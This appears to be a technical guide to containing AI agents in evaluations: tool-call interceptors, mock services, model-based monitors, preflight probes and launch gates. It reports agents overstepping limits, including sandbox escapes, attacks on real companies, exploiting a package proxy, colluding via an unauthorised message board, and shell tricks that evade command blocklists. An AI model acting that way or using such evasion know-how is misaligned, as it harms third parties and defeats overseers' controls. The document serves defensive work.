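In the disk-space example, the agent asks a file tool to delete "../shared/old". The interceptor first puts the call in standard form by working out the full path and following any symbolic link, a file that points to another location. As Anthropic points out, if the interceptor checked the path before following the link, it could approve a link inside a permitted folder that leads outside it. Here the link leads to the backups. The interceptor then looks up the object (the backups) and the effect (deletion)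 in the policy.

```
for each tool call:
    try:
        action = standard_form(call)        # full paths, links followed
        object, effect = identify(action)   # e.g. backups, delete
        if object or effect is unknown:
            decision = REFUSE
        else:
            decision = policy(object, effect)   # no matching rule: REFUSE
        write_log(call, action, decision)   # before anything happens

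        if decision is ALLOW:          result = run(action)
        else if decision is SIMULATE:  result = run_on_mock(action)
        else if decision is REFUSE:    result = refusal with a reason
        else:                          stop_run()   # includes END_RUN

        write_log(result)
        return result to the agent
    on any interceptor error:
        stop_run()
```

An ordinary tool error, such as a missing file, goes back to the agent as a tool result, but a crash in the interceptor or a full log disk ends the run. The interceptor runs the standard form of the action rather than the original call, because otherwise it might approve one action and carry out another.

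Inspect users don't have to write all of this themselves. UK AISI's *Tool Approval* describes a component that can approve a tool call, modify it, reject it, pass it to another checker or end the run. It rejects any call that no rule covers, and the tool runs only what Inspect rebuilds from the approved arguments. Hooks, which are pieces of code that Inspect runs at set points, are a poor place for an interceptor. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.hooks*, Inspect logs a warning and continues the evaluation if a hook crashes, so an interceptor written as a hook would fail open.

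The approval component also has a weakness, because a policy that the user sets for the whole evaluation overrides the one in the published task. A user who approves everything automatically to save time would disable the task's rules, so the release should check which policy is active before each run.

The pseudocode deliberately omits "ask the user". In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers each worked through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they were not working on their own projects, but people running someone else's evaluation have little reason to be more careful.

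### Where to place the interceptor

| Placement | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The tool, its arguments and the run so far | What a script does after it starts |
| Tool server, a separate program that carries out a tool's calls | The full request to that tool | Anything the agent does by other means |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, whatever started them | The purpose of an action, and changes inside a service on another machine |
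| Target service | Every request it receives and the effect on its data | Actions that don't involve the service |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect. By its analysis, a gateway in front of the tool servers checks one of these paths, the harness's own permission system checks five, and a control in the operating system could check 13. Five paths bypass every control placed above the operating system. One of these is a background process that keeps running after its tool call has returned.

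These counts are mostly theoretical, because the experiments covered only four of the paths. They also show what a perfect control could do in each position. When Toyoda and colleagues tested a real operating-system control, ActPlane, it checked seven of 15 actions and missed the rest, including all seven tool calls.

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on the system's main purpose, catching rule violations in coding work. In a replay of 114 violations, ActPlane detected 77%, while three methods that examine tool calls detected between 34% and 40%. Most of the difference came from violations inside scripts. In a separate test on the OpenAgentSafety benchmark, ActPlane stopped the harm in 78 of 106 tasks where an unprotected agent had behaved unsafely. Some of the failures were file uploads or database changes inside a service, which only the service could have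 caught.

For a public release, the harness and the mock services are the most practical places to intercept actions. An operating-system control is a useful backstop, but it may not run on the user's machine. ActPlane, for example, failed to load on two of the three Linux kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues mention trying. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a proposed specification for controls of this kind, also treats kernel enforcement as a backstop, because the kernel can apply fixed prohibitions but can't check whether an action fits the user's intent.

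### Keeping the interceptor out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit the policy file can approve its own actions. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore treats the agent as untrusted and puts the enforcement layer entirely outside it. In ActPlane, a privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions but can't weaken those rules.

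A release should keep the interceptor's code, policy and log outside the sandbox, because this placement still helps if the agent takes over the sandbox completely. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, for example, has six isolation mechanisms around its virtual machine, and Anthropic expects the two that operate outside the machine's kernel to keep working if the agent gains full administrator rights inside.

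Coding assistants that run inside the sandbox complicate interception because they execute their own tool calls. Inspect therefore checks each model response before the assistant receives it. If Inspect rejects a call, it requests another response from the model, and it ends the run after three rejected responses in a row. The log shows which calls Inspect approved, but not whether the assistant carried them out, so a grader that counted every approved call as an action could overstate the harm.

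### Why a list of forbidden commands fails

Because a shell accepts any command, an agent can get around a block on "rm", the usual command for removing files, by using "unlink" or "find -delete", or by writing a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in many harnesses, some of which contain more than a hundred filtering rules and thousands of lines of code to apply them.

A list of permitted commands has the opposite problem, because a normally harmless command can do damage. The `echo` command normally just prints text, but when followed by `>` and a filename, it overwrites that file. An agent allowed to run a project's tests can run anything in the test script, which it may have written itself.

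The shell can also change a command after the interceptor has read it. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that tried to delete a file named "~". The shell expands that character to the path of the user's home directory, so the command deleted that directory instead. A pattern for the directory's full path would not have matched the command.

The interceptor should apply detailed rules only to tools that do a few specific things, such as send an email or refund a payment. It can't reliably predict what a general shell command will do, so it is safer to run the command where it can't destroy anything of value.

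### Copies, read-only folders and snapshots

A disposable copy is the simplest protection. The harness copies the task's files into the sandbox, lets the agent change them, and deletes the sandbox afterwards. If the agent only needs to read some files, the sandbox can mount them read-only. Claude Cowork has a mode that permits reading and writing but not deletion, but this is too weak for valuable files because an agent can still erase a file's contents.

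Snapshots save the files so that the harness can restore them. They protect only against changes that somebody notices before the snapshot is discarded. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before each uncertain command but restores it only if the command reports an error. A command that deletes the wrong files usually reports success, so the system would discard the snapshot and make the loss permanent.

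YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, avoids this by holding all changes aside until the user accepts them. The agent can't accept its own changes, but it can use snapshots to undo them. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In an evaluation, that ability could change the behaviour under test, so only the harness should have access to the snapshots. A snapshot after each command also records actions that the final state can hide, such as deleting a file and later restoring it. The sandbox in *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores its state in milliseconds, which suggests that taking snapshots this often is practical.

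None of these measures can undo sending an email or reading a secret, so an interceptor or mock has to act before either action takes effect.

### Simulated success or open refusal

If the interceptor stops the agent from sending a customer list, it can return either a false success message or an error showing that the call was refused. Simulated success lets the tester see what the agent would have done next, such as deleting the sent message or lying to its user about it. This works best when the fake service keeps a record of the message, because an agent that finds no trace of it may try to send the list again by another route. For files, actually deleting a disposable copy is usually more convincing than faking the deletion.

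Openly refusing an action suits a test of whether the agent respects a limit, but the wording of the refusal can greatly affect the result. When Zheng and colleagues had ActPlane explain which rule an agent had broken and how to comply, the agent complied after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received only a bare error message. The release should use the same wording for every user and publish it, since otherwise two users could get very different results from the same model.

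Refusals also affect runs in which the agent does nothing wrong. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tested a rule-based shield that refused an average of 4.6 calls per harmless run. In 79 runs, the task failed because no permitted route to the goal existed. Unless a test is about impossible tasks, its author should confirm that every task can be solved within the policy, so that refusals don't lead the agent to look for a way around them.

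Interceptors can improve an agent's score. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) shows that small checks on a tool's arguments and the database can raise task success by preventing changes the agent couldn't have repaired. Results with and without interceptor refusals are therefore not directly comparable.

A sensible default is to use mocks for sending, publishing and paying, run file operations on copies, refuse any action the policy doesn't cover, and end the run if the agent attacks the test's protections. The log should record what the agent tried to do separately from what happened, so that a grader can count a refused attempt without reporting it as harm.

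### Fixed rules and model-based monitors

Fixed rules give the same result for the same action, so an author can test them before release. But it's hard to write a fixed rule that checks whether "clean up the old files" covered the file the agent is about to delete. A model-based monitor can read the task and judge whether the action fits it.

Anthropic's auto mode is the best-documented example. It starts with a fast filter that errs towards blocking, and a slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the slower stage reduced false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4%. But it also raised the share of real overstepping by agents that went undetected from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

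In most misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. An evaluation can reduce these errors by giving the monitor a written scope, as Anthropic now asks its external cyber evaluators to do.

Auto mode's monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to approve a bad action. In the August comparison with human testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It missed 12% of a set of attacks designed to defeat it, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

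Another reason to be cautious about model-based monitors is that users may run the release with a different monitor from the author's. When Zheng and colleagues repeated their whole test with another model, the results for a model-based filter changed much more than those for fixed patterns. Agreement between the two tests was 0.59 for the filter and 0.92 for the patterns, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model-based monitor can add protection, but the release should still be inert without it.

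### Anthropic's tests on its own incidents

After the July incidents, Anthropic built a real-time classifier for its evaluations. It looks for attempts to probe or escape the sandbox and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Anthropic then checked which of its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. It reports that the new blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably, but gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate. Anthropic had built these monitors in response to the incidents, so they should do better on these cases than on unfamiliar ones.

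The results for the older monitors are more detailed. Anthropic applied these monitors to the transcripts. For auto mode, it also reran the models in a limited number of cases to see how they reacted when an action was blocked.

| Incident | Actions auto mode would have denied | Reaction to a block | Offline monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried similar actions and met another block | Flagged about 1% of actions, too few to catch the incident |
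| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally stopped attacking the real company | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely continued the attack | Flagged the incident, but only because the model described the harm |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents but probably not the third incident. Anthropic suspects that auto mode blocked so little there because it was instructed to permit normal capture-the-flag activity, which the attack closely resembled.

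Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, in which the model claimed to be in a simulation, and showed the offline monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results. The monitor then flagged about half of the actions. But the research model's incident was discovered only through that model's reasoning. An evaluator who can run two monitors should therefore give the reasoning to one and withhold it from the other.

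Anthropic also tested the classifiers that block hacking requests in its public products, and found that these classifiers would have stopped all three runs almost immediately, but probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They would have stopped a well-behaved run just as quickly, so they are not useful as monitors for this kind of evaluation.

### Rare violations and false alarms

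Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 10 of 100,000 runs contain a violation, a monitor that detects 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs will flag about 9 violations and 1,000 harmless runs.

| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 10 | 9 |
| No violation | 99,990 | about 1,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | about 1,009 |

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, a person needs about four working weeks to find nine of the ten violations, and the last would go undetected. For half of the alerts to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless runs.

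The example is plausible. Irregular reports fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, or fewer than 10 in 100,000. A false-alarm rate of 1% may also be optimistic for hacking tests, since Irregular says most classifiers flag the legitimate attacks its tests require.

Long runs make false alarms more likely because a monitor judges each action separately. If auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action applied to a run of 500 harmless actions, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 87%. To flag only 1% of such runs, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 50,000. Auto mode handles this by returning most refusals to the agent with a reason. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, it asks the user what to do, or ends the process if no user is available.

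A monitor that produces too many alerts for people to review can still be useful for stopping runs automatically. In the example, that would waste about 1% of the runs, which most evaluators could accept. The stopped runs would not be a random sample, because a monitor is more likely to stop an agent that behaves suspiciously. The evaluator should report them separately instead of dropping them from the results.

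Someone who runs a downloaded release 100 times would expect one false alarm and a 1% chance of any real violation. After a few false alarms, many users would switch the monitor off. By default, a release should therefore end runs on fixed signals that hardly ever occur in a harmless offline test, such as a successful connection to an outside address or the use of a credential that the harness didn't create.

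## Proving that the controls are active before the agent starts

A rule that ends the run when an agent reaches an outside address has no effect if the harness never loaded it, and a run without the rule can look normal. Users therefore need to test each control in the environment where the agent is about to work. The simplest way is to have a harmless script attempt the things the agent must not be able to do. If any attempt has the wrong result, the run doesn't start.

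### Why a file, a unit test or a prompt is not enough

A configuration file doesn't prove that a control is active. The harness may have read a different file, or the software that should enforce the file may be missing, as on Kubernetes clusters whose networking plugin ignores network policies. Product names can also mislead. Aident AI's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation* notes that Google's Agent Sandbox for Kubernetes blocks private networks and the metadata service by default, but allows access to the public internet until the customer adds a policy. The guide promotes a service that Aident AI sells for keeping credentials out of sandboxes, but most of its test method works without that service.

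A unit test checks one piece of code in isolation. It can show that the allowlist function rejects an unlisted site, but it will still pass if the agent's traffic never goes through that function.

Written agreements have the same limit. A column in SC Media notes that a testing contract can define the targets and exclusions correctly while the environment is wrong. Prompts are no better as evidence. In Irregular's test, OpenAI's models had internet access even though their prompt ruled it out. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or on safeguards built into the model.

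A model's good behaviour can easily be mistaken for a working control. If an agent declines to email the customer list in a pilot run, the run doesn't test whether the email would have been blocked. An October 2026 advisory in SC Media recommends simulating a model that goes along with the forbidden request, then confirming that the system blocks the action. A script is ideal for this because it always attempts the action.

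### Where the script runs, and in what order

The script should run under the agent's account, in its container and with its environment variables, after the harness has finished setting them up. A firewall rule may apply to only one container and a file permission to only one account, so a test from the user's own terminal could produce a different result.

In harnesses such as Inspect, tools run outside the sandbox and use the network of the user's computer. The script should therefore make some of its attempts from inside the sandbox and send others through the harness as tool calls, exactly as the model would.

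The order of the checks also matters. SC Media's *What AI Validation Actually Tests* gives the example of a document search that shows users only the files they are allowed to see. A test of the search is unreliable if nobody has first checked the system that controls access. In an agent evaluation, the network check should come first because later checks send a message and use a key, and a sealed network will contain both if another control is broken.

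### Forbidden destinations and an allowed one

The script needs both negative probes, which attempt something that must fail, and positive probes, which attempt something that must succeed. With negative probes alone, a sandbox with a broken network would appear sealed because every forbidden request would fail. If the network later recovered, the agent could have internet access.

The positive probe can request a page on the allowlist or, if the list is empty, contact a mock service on the internal network. If the sandbox has no network at all, the harness can run the same script in a second container that has ordinary internet access but no agent. The request must succeed there, which shows that the script works and the destination is running.

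The forbidden destination should be a server that the evaluator owns. Its log will show whether a request arrived, even if no reply got back. Each request should carry a random code so that the script can find it in the log. It should also describe the test in plain language, because the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advises operators to make it easy for outsiders to trace their agents' activity back to them (Professional Security, *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*). A publisher could run one such server for all users, but the publisher would then see the network address of everyone who ran the test, and the server might disappear after a few years. The release should therefore let users substitute their own server.

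The script also has to distinguish a blocked request from an error returned by the destination. Aident AI's sample commands treat any error as a successful block. Amazon's metadata service, for example, can be set to require a token, and it then returns an "unauthorised" error to a request without one. The sample script would report the service as blocked even though the sandbox had reached it. Any reply from a forbidden destination should count as a failure, but a refusal from the evaluator's own proxy can count as a successful block.

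The script should repeat the negative probe for every kind of traffic the sandbox could send:

- **Web traffic:** It should try the server's name and its numeric address, with the proxy settings switched on and then off.
- **Mail, remote login and IPv6:** Each needs its own attempt because firewalls often have separate rules for them.
- **UDP:** Programs can send data this way without first setting up a connection, so the sender may see no difference between a blocked message and one that arrived. Only the receiving server's log can settle the matter.
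- **Name lookups:** The script asks for a random name under a domain that the evaluator owns. The query must not appear in the log of that domain's name server.
- **Private addresses:** The script should contact only a test address that the network's administrator has set up, and never scan an office network. For the metadata service, it should request only the base address and not the path that returns credentials.

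If the script can't tell whether a probe failed for the right reason, the run should not start.

### Messages, keys and deletions

To test the mock recipient, the script sends an email through the agent's own email tool, with a random code in the subject line. The mock mail server must then hold exactly one copy. Showing that no copy went elsewhere is harder, because mail can wait in a queue for hours before it leaves. The script should address the message to a real mailbox that the evaluator owns and confirm that nothing arrives there. It should also check that the mock's outgoing queue is empty and its relay is off, because the network block might keep the mailbox empty even if someone had switched the relay on by mistake.

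The mock database must accept the run's synthetic key and reject the same key with one character changed. Without the second check, a mock that accepts any key would pass, and the grader could not tell whether the agent had used the planted key or guessed one. The other mock services should reject the synthetic key. The script should not try it on the real provider, because that would send a login attempt to a company that has not agreed to the test.

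To test the interceptor, the harness puts a marker file with known contents in a protected folder, and the script calls the file tool to delete it. The file must be unchanged afterwards, and the interceptor's log must record that it blocked the call. The log entry is needed because ordinary file permissions could have prevented the deletion while the interceptor was not running. To rule this out, the agent's account should have permission to delete the marker. The script should also delete a second marker in the agent's working folder, where deletion is allowed, to show that the tool works. It should then try to overwrite the protected marker and to reach it through a symbolic link. The script must never use the user's real files, because a broken interceptor would allow them to be deleted.

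The table lists the checks in a workable order. Any unexpected result should prevent the run from starting, so the last column gives only the additional action.

| Control | Probe | Expected result | Action on failure, besides refusing to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Read the account name, the image's checksum and the names of the environment variables | The agent's account, the published image and no unexpected variables | Rebuild the sandbox; revoke any real credential found in it |
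| Block on the public internet | Contact the evaluator's server by each kind of traffic | No reply, and nothing in the server's log | Find out which network the sandbox has joined |
| Working network | Contact an allowed destination or a mock | The known reply | Repair the network, then repeat the negative probes |
| Name lookup | Look up a random name under the evaluator's domain | No answer, and nothing in the domain's log | Stop the name server from forwarding queries |
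| Block on private addresses | Contact the test address and the metadata service's base address | No reply of any kind | Block the route; revoke any cloud credentials the sandbox could have obtained |
| Mock recipient | Send a coded message | One copy in the mock and none elsewhere | Turn off the relay and clear the queue |
| Synthetic credential | Use the key, then an altered copy | The mock accepts only the first; other services reject both | Correct the mocks and create new keys |
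| Interceptor | Try to delete and overwrite the marker file | Refusals in the log and an unchanged file | Restart the interceptor and check which policy is active |
| Log | Write an entry, then read it from outside the sandbox | The entry is there | Free disk space or repair the connection to the log |
| Stop button | Press it during a long scripted command | Every process ends within a set time | Repair it and test the backup method too |
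| Task | Carry out the scripted solution | Full marks | Remove the task from the batch |

### Breaking each control on purpose

A faulty probe can pass even when the control it checks is off. The author should therefore test the probes by disabling each control in turn and confirming that the harness refuses to start. During these tests, a script should replace the agent and the other controls should stay on, so that disabling one control doesn't put anyone at risk.

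The author can test the preflight checks by disabling a control on purpose, for example by connecting the sandbox to an ordinary Docker network, shutting down the mock mail server or changing Inspect's sandbox setting from "docker" to "local". Each time, the harness should refuse to start and report which check failed. The author should also delete the preflight script itself. If the harness only looks for failures instead of requiring a fresh pass, it will start even though no checks have run.

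One layer can hide a fault in another. If the author switches off a proxy's filter while a firewall behind it still blocks the outside server, a test request still fails, and the check passes even though the filter is off. Each layer therefore needs its own probe. The proxy's probe requests an unlisted site and confirms that the refusal came from the proxy.

The author should introduce some faults during a run. If the author kills the interceptor between two tool calls, the next call must not take effect, and the harness must end the run. The same should happen if the log disk fills up or the network block disappears. The harness can detect a dead interceptor by requiring a response from it before every call, but it will detect a missing network block only if something keeps checking the network.

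The publisher should run all the fault tests on every version of the release. Users should repeat at least the network and interceptor tests after installation, because their computers differ from the publisher's.

### Stopping a run

The National Cyber Security Centre advises that operators should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and the Australian guidance lists testing emergency shutdown among its key actions. After the July alert, UK AISI's staff took about an hour to end every run and isolate the machines.

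A good stop test uses a scripted agent that starts a long command and a background process that writes the time to a file every second. The user then presses the stop button. The file must stop growing, and the harness must make no more model calls. The test includes a background process because closing the harness can leave its commands running in the sandbox. The user should then repeat the test with the harness frozen, shutting down the sandbox from outside instead of pressing the stop button.

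The command the agent uses to end a run also needs a test. One call from a scripted agent is enough to reveal a fault like the one in Anthropic's January incident.

Revoking a key may not end a session that is already open, because many services check the key only at login. The script should therefore log in to the mock database, have the harness revoke the key, and then confirm that a query in the open session and a new login both fail. For the model's API key, the quickest measure is to make the broker refuse further calls. The user can then revoke the key with the provider. Finally, the user should delete the sandbox and confirm that the log is still readable.

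### Checking that the task can be solved within its limits

An impossible task can lead an agent to try actions that the controls have to block. Anthropic asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when a target is offline or a task can't be completed.

UK AISI's July test provides some evidence for this, because a misconfigured prompt wrongly led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. The institute thinks near-impossible tasks encourage agents to try solutions that aren't permitted. But agents with the necessary instructions did this too, and the institute has not published how often it happened with and without the faulty prompt, so readers can't estimate how much of the behaviour the prompt caused. The institute is now adding checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved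 in the intended way.

Inspect Cyber's *Configuration Validation*, part of the documentation for Inspect's add-on for hacking evaluations, describes a cheap way to check that an evaluation is set up correctly before an agent runs. The evaluation's developer writes a script that solves the task. The harness runs the script in the real environment and passes the result to the normal scoring function, without calling a model. Any score below full marks suggests a fault. Repeating this check automatically would have been useful when a change in Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many hacking tools, made many evaluations impossible to solve. Developers who didn't rerun their solutions might have discovered the problem only when they started their full set of evaluations.

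The script should use only information available to the agent. A script that uses a password copied from the answer key will succeed even if the agent has no way to find that password. The script should also run with the final allowlist and interceptor policy in place, since either may block a necessary step.

This method would have missed the fault in UK AISI's test, because the script never reads the prompt and a permitted solution did exist. The author also needs to check that the finished prompt, with all its variables filled in, contains everything the solution requires. A second person who has not seen the solution is more likely to notice a gap.

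Broken tasks are common even at well-funded developers. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems including broken tasks, misconfigurations and opportunities to cheat. That figure may not apply to published evaluations, because teams produce training environments very quickly.

### Having the tested model look for weaknesses

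A fixed script tries only the routes its author thought of. Anthropic therefore asks organisations that test its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to have the same model examine the sandbox first. The model starts by reviewing the configuration without attacking anything. The testers then ask it to try to escape, and to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the exercise closely and run it without internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends probing at length beforehand.

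This evaluation is itself hazardous, so it should begin only after the scripted checks have passed. The publisher or an experienced institute should run it, since a student with a laptop probably can't provide close supervision or a reliable second sandbox. The publisher can run it once for each version and state which model it used and for how long. A failed escape by one model is weak evidence about a stronger model released a year later.

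Ordinary runs can't replace this exercise. None of the agents in UK AISI's July test tried to break out of the virtual machines, so those 122 runs provided little evidence of how secure the machines were. Anthropic's automated review of recent internal evaluations, by contrast, found that models had used several sandbox misconfigurations that the company's staff had not corrected, though none led to a compromise of outside systems.

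### When to repeat the checks and who may override them

Anthropic wants the configuration verified before every evaluation. In a released evaluation, the quick probes should run in every new sandbox, because one of fifty parallel sandboxes may start on a server with different rules. The full set, including the fault tests, should run again after any change to the image, harness, proxy, network policy, credentials or tools. The SC Media advisory warns against testing only at deployment. Its example is a system that has gained three document collections and two outside services in the six months since its only test.

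Long runs need repeated checks because the environment can change partway through, as it did when the target machine shut down during one of Anthropic's runs. If the harness repeats the network probes every ten minutes, an open connection can go unnoticed for about ten minutes at most. The harness should also check that the target is still running. It can hold the agent's next tool call while the probe script runs, but a background process that the agent started earlier might still detect the script. Running the probes in a matching container avoids this, provided that the same rules apply to both containers.

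Overrides of failed checks deserve suspicion. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Someone waiting for results has an even stronger incentive to dismiss a failed check as a false alarm.

A release should therefore have no option to skip a failed containment check, so that the user has to repair the fault or leave out the affected task. A determined user can still edit the code to bypass the check, but won't do so by accident. An institute may need exceptions, for instance when a probe itself is faulty. Someone who is responsible for the systems at risk and has no stake in the results should decide whether to allow one. That person should give a written reason, stored with the run's results, and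 the exception should expire when the run ends.

After a serious failure, a successful second attempt is not enough. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the July incident. It could not resume most of its evaluation work until around the start of October, after it completed the first phase of its security changes.

### How much a clean history proves

Suppose an evaluation has finished *n* runs without a harmful act. If each run has the same independent probability *p* of producing one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that is still compatible with this record at 95% confidence is the value that makes the chance 5%:

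(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*np*). Taking logarithms gives *np* ≈ 3.0, so *p* is at most about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If each run took ten hours, the low end for Anthropic's incidents, a single machine would need about 34 years to complete them.

One in 10,000 is a realistic rate to worry about because Irregular gives it as the upper limit for its own incidents. The company typically has 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At that rate, a batch of 5,000 runs would produce no incident about 61% of the time, even with unrestricted internet access.

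The 3/*n* bound also assumes that someone would notice every harmful act. If reviewers notice only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/*n*, and ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes 60,000 runs. The formula also treats runs as independent and equally risky, but in Anthropic's July review, four of the six harmful runs affected the same organisation, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). An unlucky company name raises the risk in one scenario only. If 30,000 clean runs cover 100 scenarios equally, each scenario has only 300 runs, and its rate of harm could still be 1%.

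A direct probe is much more informative about whether a control works than a run in which the agent does nothing harmful. Suppose there is initially a 10% chance that the sandbox has an open internet connection, and that an agent with such a connection does something harmful in one run in 10,000. Suppose also that a probe detects an open connection 99% of the time and never raises a false alarm. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that the connection is open after a harmless run and after a probe that finds no connection.

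| Evidence | Chance that the connection is open |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| 1,000 clean runs | 9.1% |
| 10,000 clean runs | 3.9% |
| 30,000 clean runs | 0.55% |
| One probe that finds the connection blocked | 0.11% |

The 10% and 99% are illustrative, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. Even a probe that missed one open connection in ten would reduce the chance to 1.1%, which is lower than 10,000 clean runs would bring it, and the probe takes a few seconds.

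A probe can't detect a flaw that appears only under attack. The package proxy that OpenAI's models exploited would probably have passed all the scripted checks, because it would have refused an ordinary request to an unlisted site. An evaluator with spare computing time would learn more about such flaws from supervised escape attempts than from adding the same number of ordinary runs to a clean record.

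## What the release must contain and how live operation is switched on

The preflight checks protect a user's laptop only if they come with the evaluation and the agent can't start without them. If a release contains only code, prompts and a page of safety advice, users have to add the checks and enforce them themselves.

### Contents of the package

The most important file is the manifest, which lists every outside destination, message recipient, secret, tool and interceptor in the test, in a form that both people and software can read. The harness should take its settings only from the manifest. If the author describes the network in a README but configures it in another file, the two will eventually stop matching, and users will rely on a description that is wrong.

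A typing error in the manifest should not make a run less safe. Many programs ignore settings they don't recognise, so if an author types "interceptr" above the deletion rules, the harness may load no rules and report no error. The launcher, the program that starts a run, should reject any manifest with an unknown entry. It should treat a missing entry as "none", meaning no destinations, live recipients or permitted tools.

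The release should identify its sandbox images and software packages by checksum, because a label such as "latest" may refer to different software next month. Pinning the versions also removes a common reason for giving agents internet access. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation gave agents this access on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of old bugs in real software, so that they could install packages. Newer versions of that software already contained the fixes, which gave the agents a chance to cheat.

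The manifest should set a minimum version, rather than an exact one, for Docker, the virtual machine software and the host's operating system. These keep the agent contained, and they need security updates for as long as people use the release. The harness should record the version of each that it finds.

The package also includes the preflight program with its fault tests, and a scope statement for the person running the test and for any monitor.

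The stop procedure has to end a whole batch, because agents may be working together and stopping one would then achieve very little. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then confirms that they can no longer reach any system. The article cites METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which found that about 1,200 agents with supposedly separate tasks had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

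After an ordinary run, the harness copies the logs out and deletes the sandbox and the mocks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends such single-use infrastructure where possible. After an incident, the same clean-up would destroy evidence. According to National Law Review, the agencies advise preserving environments, network logs and rejected tool calls as far as an investigation needs them. The release should therefore include a separate emergency command that stops the agents and cuts the network but keeps the disks. The harness should issue that command automatically when a check fails during a run.

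Finally, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving affected third parties a way to report incidents. The publisher should provide a shared address that will still work after the person who wrote the code has left. The publisher can't stop a run on somebody else's computer, so the launcher should also collect the user's contact details before it allows any live effect.

### The launch gate

When every preflight check succeeds, the preflight program writes a pass. The pass names the sandbox, gives the time and the result of each check, and includes a configuration hash, which is a checksum of all the settings in force. The launcher then applies a short rule:

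```
start the agent only if:
    a pass exists for this sandbox
    it shows the expected result for every required check
    its configuration hash matches the current settings
    it is less than ten minutes old
otherwise:
    refuse, print the reason and add it to the run record
```

The hash comparison detects file edits made after the checks pass. If an edit accidentally opens the network, as a custom Docker file can in Inspect, the old pass no longer matches. The time limit covers changes outside the settings, such as a laptop joining another network after waking from sleep.

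Users can also skip a launcher accidentally, for instance by running a command from an old forum post that starts the harness directly. It is safer to enforce the rule in the broker that calls the model. If the broker makes no calls without a valid pass, the agent can't take a step, however the user started the harness.

### Switching on one live capability

Some users will have a good reason to leave the mocks behind. A team might want to know whether a real mail provider accepts the attachments its agent creates. For this, the launcher should require a grant, a small file that enables one capability:

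```
capability:   send_mail
recipients:   inbox@lab.example
limit:        20 messages
approved by:  J. Smith, lab manager
reason:       test whether the provider accepts attachments
expires:      11 December 2026, 18:00
valid for:    this machine, settings sha256:41be...
```

The published release contains no grants. If the grant file is missing, empty or damaged, mail goes to the mock. Each grant is tied to one machine, so a colleague who copies the project folder doesn't also copy the permission.

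A general "--live" option would be more convenient but much more dangerous, because it would turn on all six capabilities at once. A user who wanted the agent to read one real web page would also let it use real email and delete real data. An environment variable is also a poor switch, because it can stay set after users have forgotten it.

A grant changes the preflight checks. With the grant above, the preflight program must confirm that a test message reaches the listed inbox and that messages to all other addresses still go to the mock. Every other check stays the same. The harness should check that the grant has not expired before each live action, since a run of ten hours or more can outlast it.

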